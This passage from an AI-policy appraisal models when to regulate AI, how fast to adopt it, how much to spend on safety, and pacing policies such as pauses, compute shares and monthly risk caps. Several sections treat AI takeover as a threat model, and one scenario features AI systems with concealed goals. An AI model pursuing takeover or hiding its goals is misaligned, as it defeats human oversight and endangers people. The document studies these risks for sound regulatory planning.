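p × H > (1 − p) × S

In the example, S is 40, so the right-hand side is 28. If the government could recover 30 of the 40 by repealing an unnecessary rule, S would be only 10, and the crossover would fall from 93 to about 23. If the whole cost were sunk but the probability of harm were 10%, the crossover would rise to 360.

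When H is uncertain, the decision depends on its average, so a fat tail can determine whether to act now. Suppose a harmful use would normally cause damage of 20 in the first period but has a 1-in-100 chance of causing 10,000. The unlikely outcome raises the average to about 120, so the government should act now even though that outcome will almost certainly not happen.

### When waiting teaches little

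The example favours waiting because it assumes that the government will learn the truth after one period. Suppose instead that the government might learn nothing, and that a harmful use would do another 200 of damage later if left unregulated. If the government learned nothing, it would still adopt the rule, because the expected later damage of 60 (30% of 200) exceeds the rule's cost of 40, so waiting would only have added a period of exposure. With a first-period harm of 20, the expected loss from waiting would then rise from 18 to 46, compared with 40 from acting now. Waiting is still the better choice if the chance of learning the truth is more than about 21%.

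A period without incidents is limited evidence that a use of AI is safe. If a harmful use has an even chance of causing a visible incident in the first period, a period without one reduces the probability that the use is harmful from 30% to about 18%.

With AI, officials may also learn about the wrong systems. By the time they know whether this year's models are dangerous in some respect, developers may be selling much stronger ones. If officials learned nothing about the next generation from a harmless one, they would be back at 30% each time, and waiting would have no value. That assumption is too pessimistic in general, because people's habits in using and misusing AI probably change more slowly than the models do. It is more reasonable for capabilities, since AISI's hardest cyber range, for example, stopped one generation of models but not the next.

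Acting early can also stop officials from learning whether a rule is necessary. If no harm occurs under the rule, they can't tell whether the rule prevented it or there was none to prevent. To know if they can safely repeal it, they need evidence from somewhere else, such as laboratory tests or a country without the rule.

### How fast a risky technology should spread

Most economists who model AI risk study how fast society should adopt AI, which is a slightly different question from when to regulate it. "Waiting" in their papers means holding AI back, whereas waiting to regulate usually lets AI spread. Their arguments for waiting are therefore often arguments against delaying regulation.

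In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster in store for users of the new technology. If there is, it strikes at a random time, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether the disaster exists, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should adopt the new technology once

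gain from using it this year > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck with it

Here μ is the current probability that the disaster exists, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it does, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. As μ falls, more sectors adopt the technology, beginning with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

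Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example. They assume a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average of 20 years before it strikes, a 50% chance that a sector is stuck with the new technology, and yearly damage in a sector of one to five times its output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

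A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it can do is large. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that with fast growth most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of them. When the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

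The 40-year figure also depends heavily on how soon a disaster would become apparent. If that takes two years on average instead of 20, all else equal, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives full adoption in about 12 years. The two technologies also start out equally productive, so holding back the new one sacrifices almost no output in the early years. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions, and the figures are best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

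A more important assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls such learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through use. In Gans's two-period model of learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI.

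The table below applies the model to invented numbers. Full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first, and a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting a harm. Without learning, society should adopt AI fully if the chance of harm is below one in three and otherwise not at all.

| Best level of adoption in the first period | 30% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
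|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| Learning by doing, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | 59% | 46% |
| Lab learning, reversible | 100% | 0% |
| Lab learning, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

If people can learn about AI's harms only by using it, and can stop using it, even a planner who expects more harm than good should adopt it fully for one period to find out. If they cannot stop, a planner who expects more good than harm should adopt it more slowly, and one who expects slightly more harm than good should adopt a limited amount. If people can learn about the harms in a laboratory and adoption is irreversible, both planners should wait for the results. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about how people discover harms.

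The answer probably depends on the harm. Gans notes that pre-screening is common for drugs and buildings, but that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how people change their behaviour. For example, generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, yet give them new ways to learn in the longer term. AISI can measure a model's hacking skills in a cyber range, but a similar test could hardly show how the model will affect schools. Learning by doing is also a poor method for harms too large for society to bear. Gans is concerned mostly with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, not extinction.

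### Developers who bear little of the harm

In the theory so far, a single planner makes every decision. In reality, developers decide what to build and release, and most of the harm may fall on other people.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a developer who chooses how novel to make an algorithm. The more the algorithm differs from existing ones, the more uncertain its side effects are. The developer collects the algorithm's full value through its price but bears only its own share of any harm. In a society of 99 households and one developer, the developer is willing to release an algorithm whose expected harm is up to 100 times what society should accept. It also makes the algorithm more novel than is best for society.

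If nobody can test an algorithm before release, a legal limit on novelty is enough to stop developers from choosing algorithms that are too risky. If developers can test on a small group, Guerreiro and colleagues find that requiring a regulator's approval is not enough, because developers still take too much risk. Making them pay for all the harm would work, but a company cannot pay more than it has. When liability is capped at the developer's revenue, combining it with mandatory testing comes close to the best outcome. The exception is a small change to a familiar product, where testing wastes time. Rebelo compared such testing to running a new clinical trial because an aspirin pill has changed colour.

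In a new version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) drop the choice of novelty and assume that developers are sincerely more optimistic about the risks than the regulator. Even unlimited liability then works badly, because developers who think they will never have to pay are not deterred. A tax on expected harm could correct for their optimism only if the regulator knew how optimistic they were, and they would have an incentive to misreport it. The best policy has two stages. In the first, the regulator either permits release or restricts the algorithm to a test group of limited size. In the second, it uses the results to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues consider Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, to be similar.

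This policy relies on the regulator being able to withdraw an algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then permits algorithms with positive expected net benefits and forbids the rest. But giving the second period no weight also removes any reason to hold a product back while researchers study it, and that reason was Arrow and Fisher's main point. Guerreiro and colleagues' model is therefore more useful for AI products that a company runs on its own servers and can switch off than for those that anyone can download and keep.

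Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, keep the irreversibility and allow both kinds of learning. A firm learns by scaling up its technology and by letting time pass, but it can never scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it weighs the benefits more heavily, or the harms less heavily, than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level where it would stop scaling up if it controlled the technology itself, and revises its plan for later periods as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the firm chooses its own scale and pays no tax.

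Suppose the regulator caps the firm at 100,000 users this year. The cap prevents the firm from expanding to a million users, but the firm can still stop at 20,000 if it has seen a worrying test result. The regulator has no reason to object to the lower number, because evidence that makes a risk-loving firm cautious would make society even more cautious. The regulator can therefore benefit from the firm's private knowledge without asking for it. This matters because, as the two economists' earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), notes, developers who disagree with regulators have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

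Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees society a better outcome than the speed limit when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what the firm wants. This approach is less extreme than applying maximin to the technology itself, because the regulator assumes the worst only about the firm and still uses ordinary probabilities for whether the technology is dangerous. The paper also proves that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will always want to keep. A regulator that promises future taxes or rewards may later regret the promise, and a firm that expects this can exploit it. Under the speed limit, each period's cap is the one the regulator would choose at that point anyway.

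The proofs do not show where to set the cap. The regulator also needs a measure of scale that stays meaningful, which is a problem if it uses raw computing power. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals in countries without a cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not argue that a limit is needed today, and they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight.

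Slowing down can also give people time to make a technology safer through research or new institutions. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time. The same reason may justify a complete pause, which Gan (not Gans) has modelled.

### Two policy readings

The same theory has led policy writers to different advice. In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses it to argue against passing AI bills. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option and give up some of it when they adopt a new rule, so they should usually respond to a widening gap between law and technology by waiting to see where problems arise. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated,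 because the US federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, along with consumer protection and the power to recall products.

In the worked example, this advice is clearly right when the first-period harm is 20. It remains right even if delay makes the rule much more expensive, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests it might. If the rule's cost rises from 40 to 100 while the government waits, the expected loss from waiting is 36, still less than the loss of 40 from acting now.

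When the first-period harm is 120, whether to wait depends on how much of that harm existing law prevents. If it prevents half, waiting loses 30 and is again the better choice. If it prevents a tenth, waiting loses about 44. Rinehart lists regulators' powers but does not estimate how much harm those powers prevent, and that estimate matters more here than the theory of options.

Rinehart also holds that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks. That makes sense if a warning comes while the government can still act. But if all the harm happens in the first period, the government detects it too late for a rule to help.

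An option to act later is also worth less to a government that acts slowly. In the example, the government can adopt the rule as soon as it knows the use is harmful. If passing the rule then takes four more periods, each adding 20 of harm, the expected loss from waiting rises from 18 to 42. Having a rule ready is therefore worth up to 24 to a government that intends to wait. Rinehart's argument is strongest for a legislature that uses the time to prepare. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock call for governments to do something close to this on a large scale.

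Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, treat a rule as an investment that gives the government options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They want officials to monitor both the rule and the technology and to reopen decisions when the evidence changes. They still think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be near-existential.

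Adding two more policies to the example tests this. One is a half-strength rule that costs 10, stops half of the first-period harm, and costs another 30 to complete if the use proves harmful. The other is the full rule, with a repeal that recovers 30 of its cost of 40 if the use proves harmless. In every row, the government learns after one period whether the use is harmful.

| Expected loss | First-period harm of 20 | First-period harm of 120 |
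|---|---|---|
| Full rule now, all costs sunk | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, adopt the rule if needed | 18 | 48 |
| Half-strength rule now, expand if needed | 22 | 37 |
| Full rule now, repeal if not needed | 19 | 19 |

The options to expand and abandon make early action much cheaper. The half-strength rule never costs much more than waiting, and it costs less when the harm is large. The full rule with the option to repeal costs almost the same as waiting in the mild case and less than half as much in the severe one. Gibson and Tang can therefore consistently favour both flexibility and caution, because being able to undo a rule cheaply also lowers the cost of adopting it as a precaution.

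Their caution comes from the size of the possible harm, though, not from the theory of options. That theory favours whichever step the government can reverse at lower cost. A duty to report serious incidents has small sunk costs, and a government can drop it in a year. S could be far more than 40 for a ban on new models, even if the government can lift the ban at any time, because some losses from delay are permanent.

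The 19 in the last row is also optimistic. It assumes that officials will discover that the use was harmless while their own rule suppresses the evidence, and then persuade a legislature to repeal a rule that appears to be working. If they have only an even chance of doing both, the expected loss is 29.5. Waiting is then clearly better when the first-period harm is 20, and acting early is still clearly better when it is 120.

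## Calibrated models of safety spending and the pace of AI development

The last two sections used invented numbers to illustrate arguments. Some economists instead calibrate their models, choosing numbers that make a model match known or assumed facts, and then calculate what a government should do. Some of these numbers are measurements, such as average consumption per person. Others are judgements, such as the chance that AI kills everyone. Both kinds go into the same equations, so it takes some work to see which numbers the answer depends on.

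### How much risk to accept for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, about $10 million for an American with 40 years left to live. That makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of using the AI is worthwhile as long as

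yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth from AI

If the risk is 1% a year, the left-hand side is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the left-hand side is 12% and society should not start.

Even at a 1% risk, society should eventually stop, because people value their lives more as they get richer. How soon it should stop depends on μ, which, as in the Ramsey formula, measures how quickly extra money matters less to people as they get richer. The 1.5% row below applies Jones's formula to a risk between the two he considers.

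| Yearly risk | Best length of use if μ = 1 | Best length of use if μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 years (33% total risk) | 4.5 years (4% total risk) |
| 1.5% | 7 years (10% total risk) | 1 year (1% total risk) |
| 2% | None | None |

Jones describes the values of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". An official could not determine from existing evidence which is closer to the truth, yet one value leads to 40 years of AI and the other to none.

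A second model in the same paper replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts AI. With μ at 2, raising growth permanently from 2% to 10% justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite consumption would justify only 7.1%, because very rich people gain almost nothing from becoming richer. But if AI also halves the yearly death rate, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%. The assumption about medicine matters far more here than the one about wealth, because longer lives directly offset the risk of extinction.

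A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects health. In the case of infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not improve health, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

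### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build AI despite the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

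The model then allows for the possibility that spending may not work well. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

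| Changed input | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%.

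These shares look much too high for the inputs, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but sets the benefit against the loss of one year's consumption.

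When both sides of the calculation cover ten years, optimal spending is zero at a 1% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and the optimum reaches 15.8% of GDP at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so anyone who accepts those figures still has a case for spending heavily. In the abstract of his published chapter (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. With the corrected arithmetic, that conclusion requires a higher risk than the 0% to 2% in his main set of random runs.

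### Adding up risk over time

Jones treats the danger as a single event. To study the pace of development, economists need the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in each month or year. They add up the hazard over the whole period to get H, the cumulative hazard, and convert it into a probability:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and an 11.3% probability of catastrophe. The probability is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once. The gap is much wider for large risks. A probability of 40% corresponds to an H of 0.51, and 75% to 1.39.

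Whether slowing down lowers H depends on where the danger comes from. "State" hazard builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists. "Step" hazard comes from each advance, such as training a stronger model with unknown properties. If a dangerous stage of development lasts 50 years with a state hazard of 1% a year, the total risk is 39%, and passing through the stage twice as fast cuts it to 22%. If the danger comes instead from 50 experiments with a hazard of 1% each, the total is 39% at either speed. But if rushing raises the hazard of each experiment to 1.5%, the total rises to 53%.

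Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this distinction to argue that halting development is not necessarily safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops developing remains exposed to it. Growth can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

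Trammell and Aschenbrenner's (2024) argument is a good reason not to count every delay as a gain in safety. It is a weaker reason to speed up AI in particular, because it concerns an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. If AI advances quickly while the research that would make it safe does not, the protective technologies may arrive too late.

### Four ways to slow AI development

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for slowing the leading American developers. The simplest is a temporary pause in which developers use all their computing capacity ("compute") to serve customers. Another sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Developers would have to publish that research, so they would gain little by passing off work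 on stronger models as safety work. A third lets developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

The last option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each developer's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, say, 1% a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if it is done well, but the cap depends on the assessors' judgement, and developers would pressure them. A 1% monthly cap is also extremely loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours.

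The AI Futures Project illustrates the cap with an example in which AI takes 18 months to get from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost all intellectual work. In the example, the chance that AI takes over irreversibly during this period is 75% at full speed and about 40% with the cap. The group says that it is highly uncertain and gives these numbers "for the sake of example". It also estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

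### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model around these figures. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement, and other estimates are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

In Gan's model, a developer divides its compute among customers (45% at full speed), research to make models more capable (50%) and safety research (5%). Total compute doubles every six months. Capability research speeds up as models improve, and safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model:

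Monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

Gan asks whether a government can promise both to keep the combined hazard from three developers at or below 4.9% a month and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The limit on delay is meant to prevent a rival country from overtaking.

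The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's example, assuming that a 12-month pause causes the fall in risk from 75% to 40%. This implies that each month of safety research, at the usual 5% share of compute, reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. If risk in the example fell only to 60%, the same method would give 3.6%, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

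Safety research takes time. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so the developer has to halve it almost six times. Even if the developer puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates, no rule can get the hazard down to the ceiling in that time.

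### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay" that can fulfill both promises if safety research is productive enough. Versions of the policy differ in how much compute they give safety research.

1. For 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research. Its models get no stronger and its customers get nothing.
2. Over those months its compute quadruples. It can now repeat the original path of development with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%.
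3. It puts the other 87.5% into safety research until month 30, when it reaches the final model. Each level of capability arrives exactly 12 months late.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan estimates, a threshold he calls the productivity bound. He leaves open whether any rule would work if productivity is between 57% and 69% of his estimate.

At the productivity bound, where safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan estimates, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. The risk at full speed is 75% if productivity matches Gan's estimate and 94% if it is half that. At the bound, full speed would therefore carry a risk above 75%, so comparing 8% with 75% understates how much the policy reduces the risk within the model.

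The policy removes 13% of the value that customers would get from AI services over five years, including all the value they would get in the first two. The five-year figure looks small because compute keeps growing, so the first two years supply only about 7% of the five-year total at full speed. The 13% figure is a misleading summary of the loss for a government that has to defend 30 months without any service to customers.

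Better evidence would make the policy much cheaper. If a government could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan's estimate, the developer could spend 7.5 months learning and then give customers 39% of its compute. The five-year cost would fall to 4.1%, and the risk would still be 8%.

The policy also depends on several other judgements:

| Changed input | Original result | New result |
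|---|---|---|
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | Costs 13% of five-year services | Costs 43% |
| Half of safety knowledge no longer works on the final model | Needs 69% of estimated productivity | Needs 107% |
| Risk at full speed is 5%, not 75% | Needs 69% of estimated productivity | Still needs 69%, with a ceiling of 0.18% a month |

The last row shows that the feasibility result holds without the 75% figure, provided the government tightens the ceiling in proportion. The size of the benefit still depends on that figure, because a policy cannot remove 67 percentage points from a 5% risk.

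The best time to pause depends on how safety knowledge builds up and fades. In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause should start immediately. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of early knowledge is lost, the pause should start in month 9. Starting immediately would still reduce the risk by 45 percentage points, compared with 48 for starting in month 9.

### When safety research achieves nothing

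Gan also tests the AI Futures Project's options, adjusting each to use the same 12 months of delay. The table shows the percentage-point change in the risk of catastrophe from a baseline of 75%.

| Option | Safety research as productive as estimated | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Minimum shares of compute | −58.6 | +5.4 |
| Only older models for AI research | −6.8 | +16.8 |
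| Cap on monthly risk | −10.5 | Development never finishes |

If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares increase the risk because developers spend longer with each dangerous model, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning would suggest. The pause still helps a little because it comes while models are fairly safe, and the accumulated compute lets the developer pass through the more dangerous stages faster. This would no longer hold if rushing made each step sufficiently more dangerous.

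The cap on monthly risk and the deadline together still allow a high total risk, because a hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay does far better only because its hazard stays well below the cap for most of that time.

If safety research is half as productive as estimated, a developer that meets the cap by slowing down needs 25 extra months instead of 12. Its total risk is 6.6 percentage points higher than at full speed, assuming that full speed still carries a 75% risk. If Gan instead keeps the models' underlying danger fixed, so that full speed becomes riskier too, the cap reduces risk by 5.4 percentage points. Whether the cap raises or lowers risk therefore depends on a technical choice that a summary table would probably leave out.

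### Using the models in an appraisal

An official could not responsibly use Jones's 15.8% or Gan's 8% as an estimate in an impact assessment. Gan says the magnitudes in his scenario are judgements. He also makes important simplifications. He assumes that developers obey the rule and that their compute grows at the same rate whatever the government does, and he includes the rival country only as a deadline.

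The two models also do not combine into a net present value. Gan measures lost services and reduced risk separately. The risk is far too large for the value of a statistical life to apply, so his 67-percentage-point reduction cannot be multiplied by $10 million a life to give a benefit of $6.7 million per person.

The thresholds are more useful because officials can treat them as a break-even analysis. In Jones's model, with its units corrected and his other assumptions unchanged, safety spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Gan's model gives the minimum productivity that safety research would need for a government to be able to promise both a ceiling and a deadline.

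Officials can also check which options still reduce the risk when the assumptions change. Gan compared the options under ten assumptions about safety research and how long the danger lasts. Minimum shares of compute reduced the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points, while the effect of the monthly cap ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. All ten assume that safety research works to some degree, so the comparison gives officials a reason to prefer minimum shares only if they already believe that.

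The productivity of safety research in Gan's model plays much the same role as e, the share of the risk that a rule removes, in the break-even formula. Gan's model shows that e depends on factors such as whether lessons from today's AI models still apply to stronger ones. Researchers could start testing that now by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of AI models still work on the next.

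## Scenario-based appraisal

Gan compared his options under ten sets of assumptions. Scenario-based appraisal applies the same idea to an ordinary impact assessment. Officials replace the single baseline with several possible futures, estimate how each option would do in each future, and look for an option with tolerable results in all of them.

### Why one forecast may not be enough

Officials need probabilities to calculate an expected loss, but many AI experts are reluctant to supply them. For the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consulted experts who had little confidence in their ability to predict progress. The paper concludes that by 2030 AI could plausibly be at about its 2025 level or broadly surpass human abilities. An official who averaged those possibilities would plan for an outcome in between, which few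 of the experts may have expected.

Analysts call this problem deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. A bet on a fair die is uncertain but not deeply so, because everyone accepts the odds.

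The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a stronger definition, under which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data cannot resolve the uncertainty. That seems too strong for AI as a whole. Testers can measure a model's hacking skills on a cyber range, but no test can show how far governments will cooperate in 2030. An appraiser can therefore use probabilities for some inputs and scenarios for others.

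### Robust decision making

RAND uses a method called robust decision making for problems of this kind in water supply, energy and coastal protection. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains that the method uses computers to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts usually agree on a forecast and then choose a policy to suit it. Lempert (2020) describes robust decision making as working backwards, starting with a policy and searching for the futures in which it fails.

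The steps below apply the method to a hypothetical law that requires developers to pass a fixed safety test. The test stops being informative once AI capability has doubled more than four times.

1. **Frame the decision.** Officials list the options, the goals and the main unknowns. Here the unknowns are how fast capability doubles and how long the government needs to replace the test.
2. **Generate many futures.** Capability may double every 3, 6 or 12 months, and replacing the test may take one, two or three years. That gives nine combinations. A computer model with more unknowns could run thousands.
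3. **Find where the option fails.** The test goes out of date in three of the nine futures. Two combine a three-year delay with a doubling time of 3 or 6 months, and the other combines a two-year delay with a doubling time of 3 months. Fast progress alone does not cause the failure, because a one-year delay is safe at every speed.
4. **Weigh the trade-offs.** Letting the regulator replace the test within a year would remove all three failures, but legislators would give up some control.
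5. **Add new options and futures, then repeat.** If capability doubled every two months, the improved law would fail too, since six doublings fit into a year.

According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the cycle continues until the decision-makers settle on a strategy they consider robust. A robust option must avoid doing very badly in the futures that people take seriously, but it need not be the best in any future.

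Officials use the third step to identify which unknown to watch. At METR's measured doubling time of about 129 days, four doublings take about 17 months, so the hypothetical test would fail if the government needed two years to replace it. Officials could work this out without forecasting AI capabilities in 2030.

### Comparing options by regret

Officials choosing between several options also need a measure of how badly each can do. One such measure is regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. The table gives invented losses, in billions of euros, for three speeds of AI progress. The rule with triggers starts with light duties and tightens when agreed warning signs appear.

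| Option | Slow | Medium | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 30 | 200 | 150 |
| Strict fixed rule | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Rule with triggers | 15 | 25 | 80 | 30 |

The lowest possible loss is 0 if progress is slow, 25 if it is medium and 50 if it is fast. Having no rule is best if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, the loss is 150 higher than under the strict rule. The strict rule leads to a loss of 60 if progress is slow. The rule with triggers is never more than 30 worse than the best choice, so an official who wants to minimize the largest regret would pick it.

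Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it selects the strict rule instead. The strict rule's worst loss is 60, against 80 for the rule with triggers and 200 for no rule. Regret gives some weight to the slow future, in which the strict rule would impose large costs without any benefit.

Officials who do have probabilities can multiply them by the losses:

| Expected loss | Slow 50%, medium 30%, fast 20% | Slow 90%, medium 9%, fast 1% |
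|---|---|---|
| No rule | 49 | 4.7 |
| Strict fixed rule | 52 | 58.1 |
| Rule with triggers | 31 | 16.6 |

The rule with triggers has the lowest expected loss under the first set of probabilities, but having no rule does under the second. Anyone who is confident that fast progress has only a 1% chance, and is willing to judge options by expected loss, should reject the rule with triggers even though it has the smallest regret.

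Minimising regret therefore still requires officials to make some judgement about probabilities, because it makes sense only if every future on the list is likely enough to deserve attention. How likely is enough depends partly on the size of the losses. If a fast future without a rule would cause a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, as it could if losses have a fat tail, the expected loss from having no rule would rise to 22.7 even at a 1% chance, and the rule with triggers would again be better.

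Officials can also calculate the probabilities at which the best option changes, as in a break-even analysis. If the slow future stays five-thirds as likely as the medium one, the rule with triggers has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of fast progress is between about 6% and 53%. Two experts who put that chance at 10% and 50% can therefore support the same rule.

### Scenarios that governments have written

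The Government Office for Science, which brings scientific advice into British policymaking, published its current AI scenarios in June 2026. It worked with the AI Security Institute and the government's technology department. All five describe the year 2030:

| Scenario | AI compared with people | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, and most harms contained |
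| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Downloadable models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Shared safety standards and an economic boom |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Many workers displaced, and profits flow abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with concealed goals |

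More than 70 experts contributed to the first set of scenarios in 2023. They chose five unknowns that were both important and very uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 set uses much the same unknowns but separates job losses from the spread of AI.

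These scenarios improve on the invented table because they account for more than speed. An official using a single "slow progress" column would group Slow Burn with Open Frontier, since both score 1 out of 5 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. A rule that covered a few large developers might work adequately in Slow Burn but miss much of the misuse in Open Frontier.

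The scenarios also leave out any new action by the British government, so each can serve as a baseline. The Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely the scenarios are. It wants departments to share the set and work out what each one would mean for their own field.

Hobbs and colleagues set out four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and assign no probabilities to them. They score AI in each scenario on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. These scores help officials describe the technology precisely, but an appraiser still has to add the harms, costs and policy options.

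Scenarios go out of date, as baselines do. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their lowest scenario AI stays at roughly its level at that time. AISI's cyber-range results show that AI has since moved well past that level, so a stall now would leave it at a higher one. In the British office's report, published four months after the OECD paper, even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026.

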